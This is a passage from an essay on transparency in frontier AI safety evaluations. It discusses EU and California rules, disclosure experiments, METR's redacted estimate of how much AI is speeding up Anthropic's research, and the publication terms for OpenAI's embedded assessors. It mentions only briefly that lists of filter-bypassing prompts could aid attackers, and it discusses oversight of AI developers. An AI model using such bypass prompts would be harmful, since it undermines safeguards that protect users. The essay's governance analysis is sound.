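The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring developers to explain these choices in writing. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter have to define measurable risk tiers, justify them and allow a safety margin. They also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders had any input.

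European regulators should therefore receive the scenario, the evidence, the threshold and an account of the decision. The public may receive only a summary, from which the company can remove commercially sensitive details. The Code doesn't require a company to say how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm, or what the conclusion would be under another threshold.

STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, covers public reports of chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they scored it, how they elicited the model's best performance, how well people did on the same questions, and what results would have changed their conclusion. That last item would have exposed how vague many company thresholds are. But STREAM concentrates on the quality of the evidence, so a developer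 can follow it without revealing who set the threshold or who would suffer if it was wrong.

California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires developers that remove material from a published safety document to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the full text for five years.

Newer proposals mostly extend the evidence requirements. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* asks organisations which risk metrics they use and "with what caveats". One organisation answered that it combines measures such as the frequency of flagged outputs with expert judgment, and that it describes some limitations in its system cards. It gave no threshold and did not say how harmful errors would be, and the pilot doesn't ask for either.

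*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a stricter code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured register of uncertainties. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person can't give a precise rate for the field. They suggest that researchers already admit uncertainty in general terms but lack independent checks and structured records. A separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured registers. Navaie's register would cover uncertainty about the facts, so to record value judgments as well, evaluators would need to add columns for who made each decision and who bears the consequences if it is wrong.

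### Whether disclosure earns trust

Kevin Elliott had argued that scientists should state their values openly. In 2017, he and colleagues published two online experiments, each with about 500 US adults, testing how people react when scientists do so. Participants read a statement by a fictional scientist about bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. Disclosing a priority such as public health or economic growth could lower people's trust in the scientist and in the conclusion. Disclosure reduced trust less when readers shared the priority, or when the scientist's conclusion went against that priority.

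Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2022 and did not find the effect of shared values. People trusted a scientist who put public health first more than one who put economic growth first, whatever their own priorities. If this holds generally, companies have an incentive to announce admirable priorities. Readers should therefore pay more attention to a specific choice, such as a factor of two, than to a statement that a company puts safety first.

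These experiments tested one person's broad statement of priorities, not a table of choices or a paragraph like the rewritten one, which could affect readers quite differently. Experiments on stating uncertainty are closer in form to the rewritten paragraph. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range lowered trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more.

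Higher trust is also the wrong goal if the evaluator doesn't deserve it. Winsberg and Harvard hold that transparency should let people find out when scientists' choices conflict with the values those people hold. By that standard, a company that loses trust after publishing that it gives errors too little weight has disclosed this successfully. Successful disclosure may still not improve decisions. Harvard and Winsberg conclude that health economists can combine registers, guidelines and panels, since the methods are mostly compatible, but that researchers still need to study their effects.

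### Too much information, too little, and the wrong kind

Elliott and others hope that readers will trace a disputed conclusion back to the choice they disagree with. Schroeder doubts that many people have the time or skill to do this, and Harvard and Winsberg see the same difficulty with health-economics models, even when anyone can download the code. Evaluators can reduce the burden by publishing in layers, with a headline for the public, a paragraph for officials and a register for specialists. The layers have to agree, though, and people who read only the headline rely on specialists to notice if the register contradicts it.

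Selective disclosure is harder to detect. A developer could publish 40 harmless choices and omit the one that determined the conclusion, and the long list would make the report look open. An outsider who sees the internal records can check for this. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR had received the list of questions in a document that Anthropic did not publish, so readers of the public report had much less basis for judging the framing.

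Some evidence would help an attacker if published, such as a list of the prompts that got past a model's filters or a description of the laboratory step at which the model was most useful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse as one reason for withholding information, along with the commercial sensitivity of details such as computing power and training. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding when information is too hazardous to share.

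Hardly any of the value judgments in the invented register would be dangerous to disclose. An attacker gains nothing useful from knowing that the company set its threshold at a doubling, or that its chief executive thought a miss twice as bad as a false alarm. A developer could publish nearly all of the register and still keep the prompts and laboratory details secret.

### METR's redacted evidence

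The hardest case so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

METR published much of what a register and a specification analysis would contain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. The team was not unanimous, and METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised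 it.

Readers can use these numbers to judge whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress. The main interval implies a roughly 40% probability that benchmark progress had at least doubled, so anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm would treat that part of the threshold as met. The other analyses would raise or lower this probability substantially.

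Benchmarks were only part of METR's case, however, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say which findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

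Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR had to make judgments that outsiders cannot repeat. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether progress could accelerate further towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), where AI systems build better AI systems.

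Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second concern is serious, because faster competitors could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell why Anthropic made a particular redaction.

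Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for vague wording. Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Disclosing that the figure could be higher would probably not have helped a competitor, but it would have shown the public that the threshold might already be met.

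### Publication terms for outside assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations are METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. The terms that Apollo Research and Transluce have described differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
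|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publishing | None announced | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
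| What the assessor may say about the gaps | Whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

According to the details quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the most valuable of these terms is Apollo Research's ban on removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff said, Apollo Research can report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo Research's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency".

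Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will study at least one internal model but publish results only for released ones. This limit could matter more than any redaction. At Anthropic, adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz, and made it harder to explain the rise as a single jump. Transluce will, however, list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which would show readers some of the questions it could not pursue.

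Critics think the access is too narrow for the reports to reach firm conclusions. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers warned in December that the limits could leave Apollo Research without a definitive finding. A clear statement that the evidence was insufficient would still be worth publishing, as long as OpenAI didn't present it as evidence that there were no problems.

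Evaluators can depend on a company for more than money. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access, and an assessor who hopes to return next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may not correct for the bias it causes. In experiments published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins and earned more if those people guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. The effect may be smaller for AI assessors, who have professional reputations to protect, but a second opinion is still a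 better safeguard than a disclosure.

Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can, partly so that outside scientists can judge the assessors. Where a company has good reason for secrecy, someone independent of both the company and the assessor could read the full version. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question management, but it belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should ask for METR's full report. They could then check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions, without Anthropic having to show it to its competitors.
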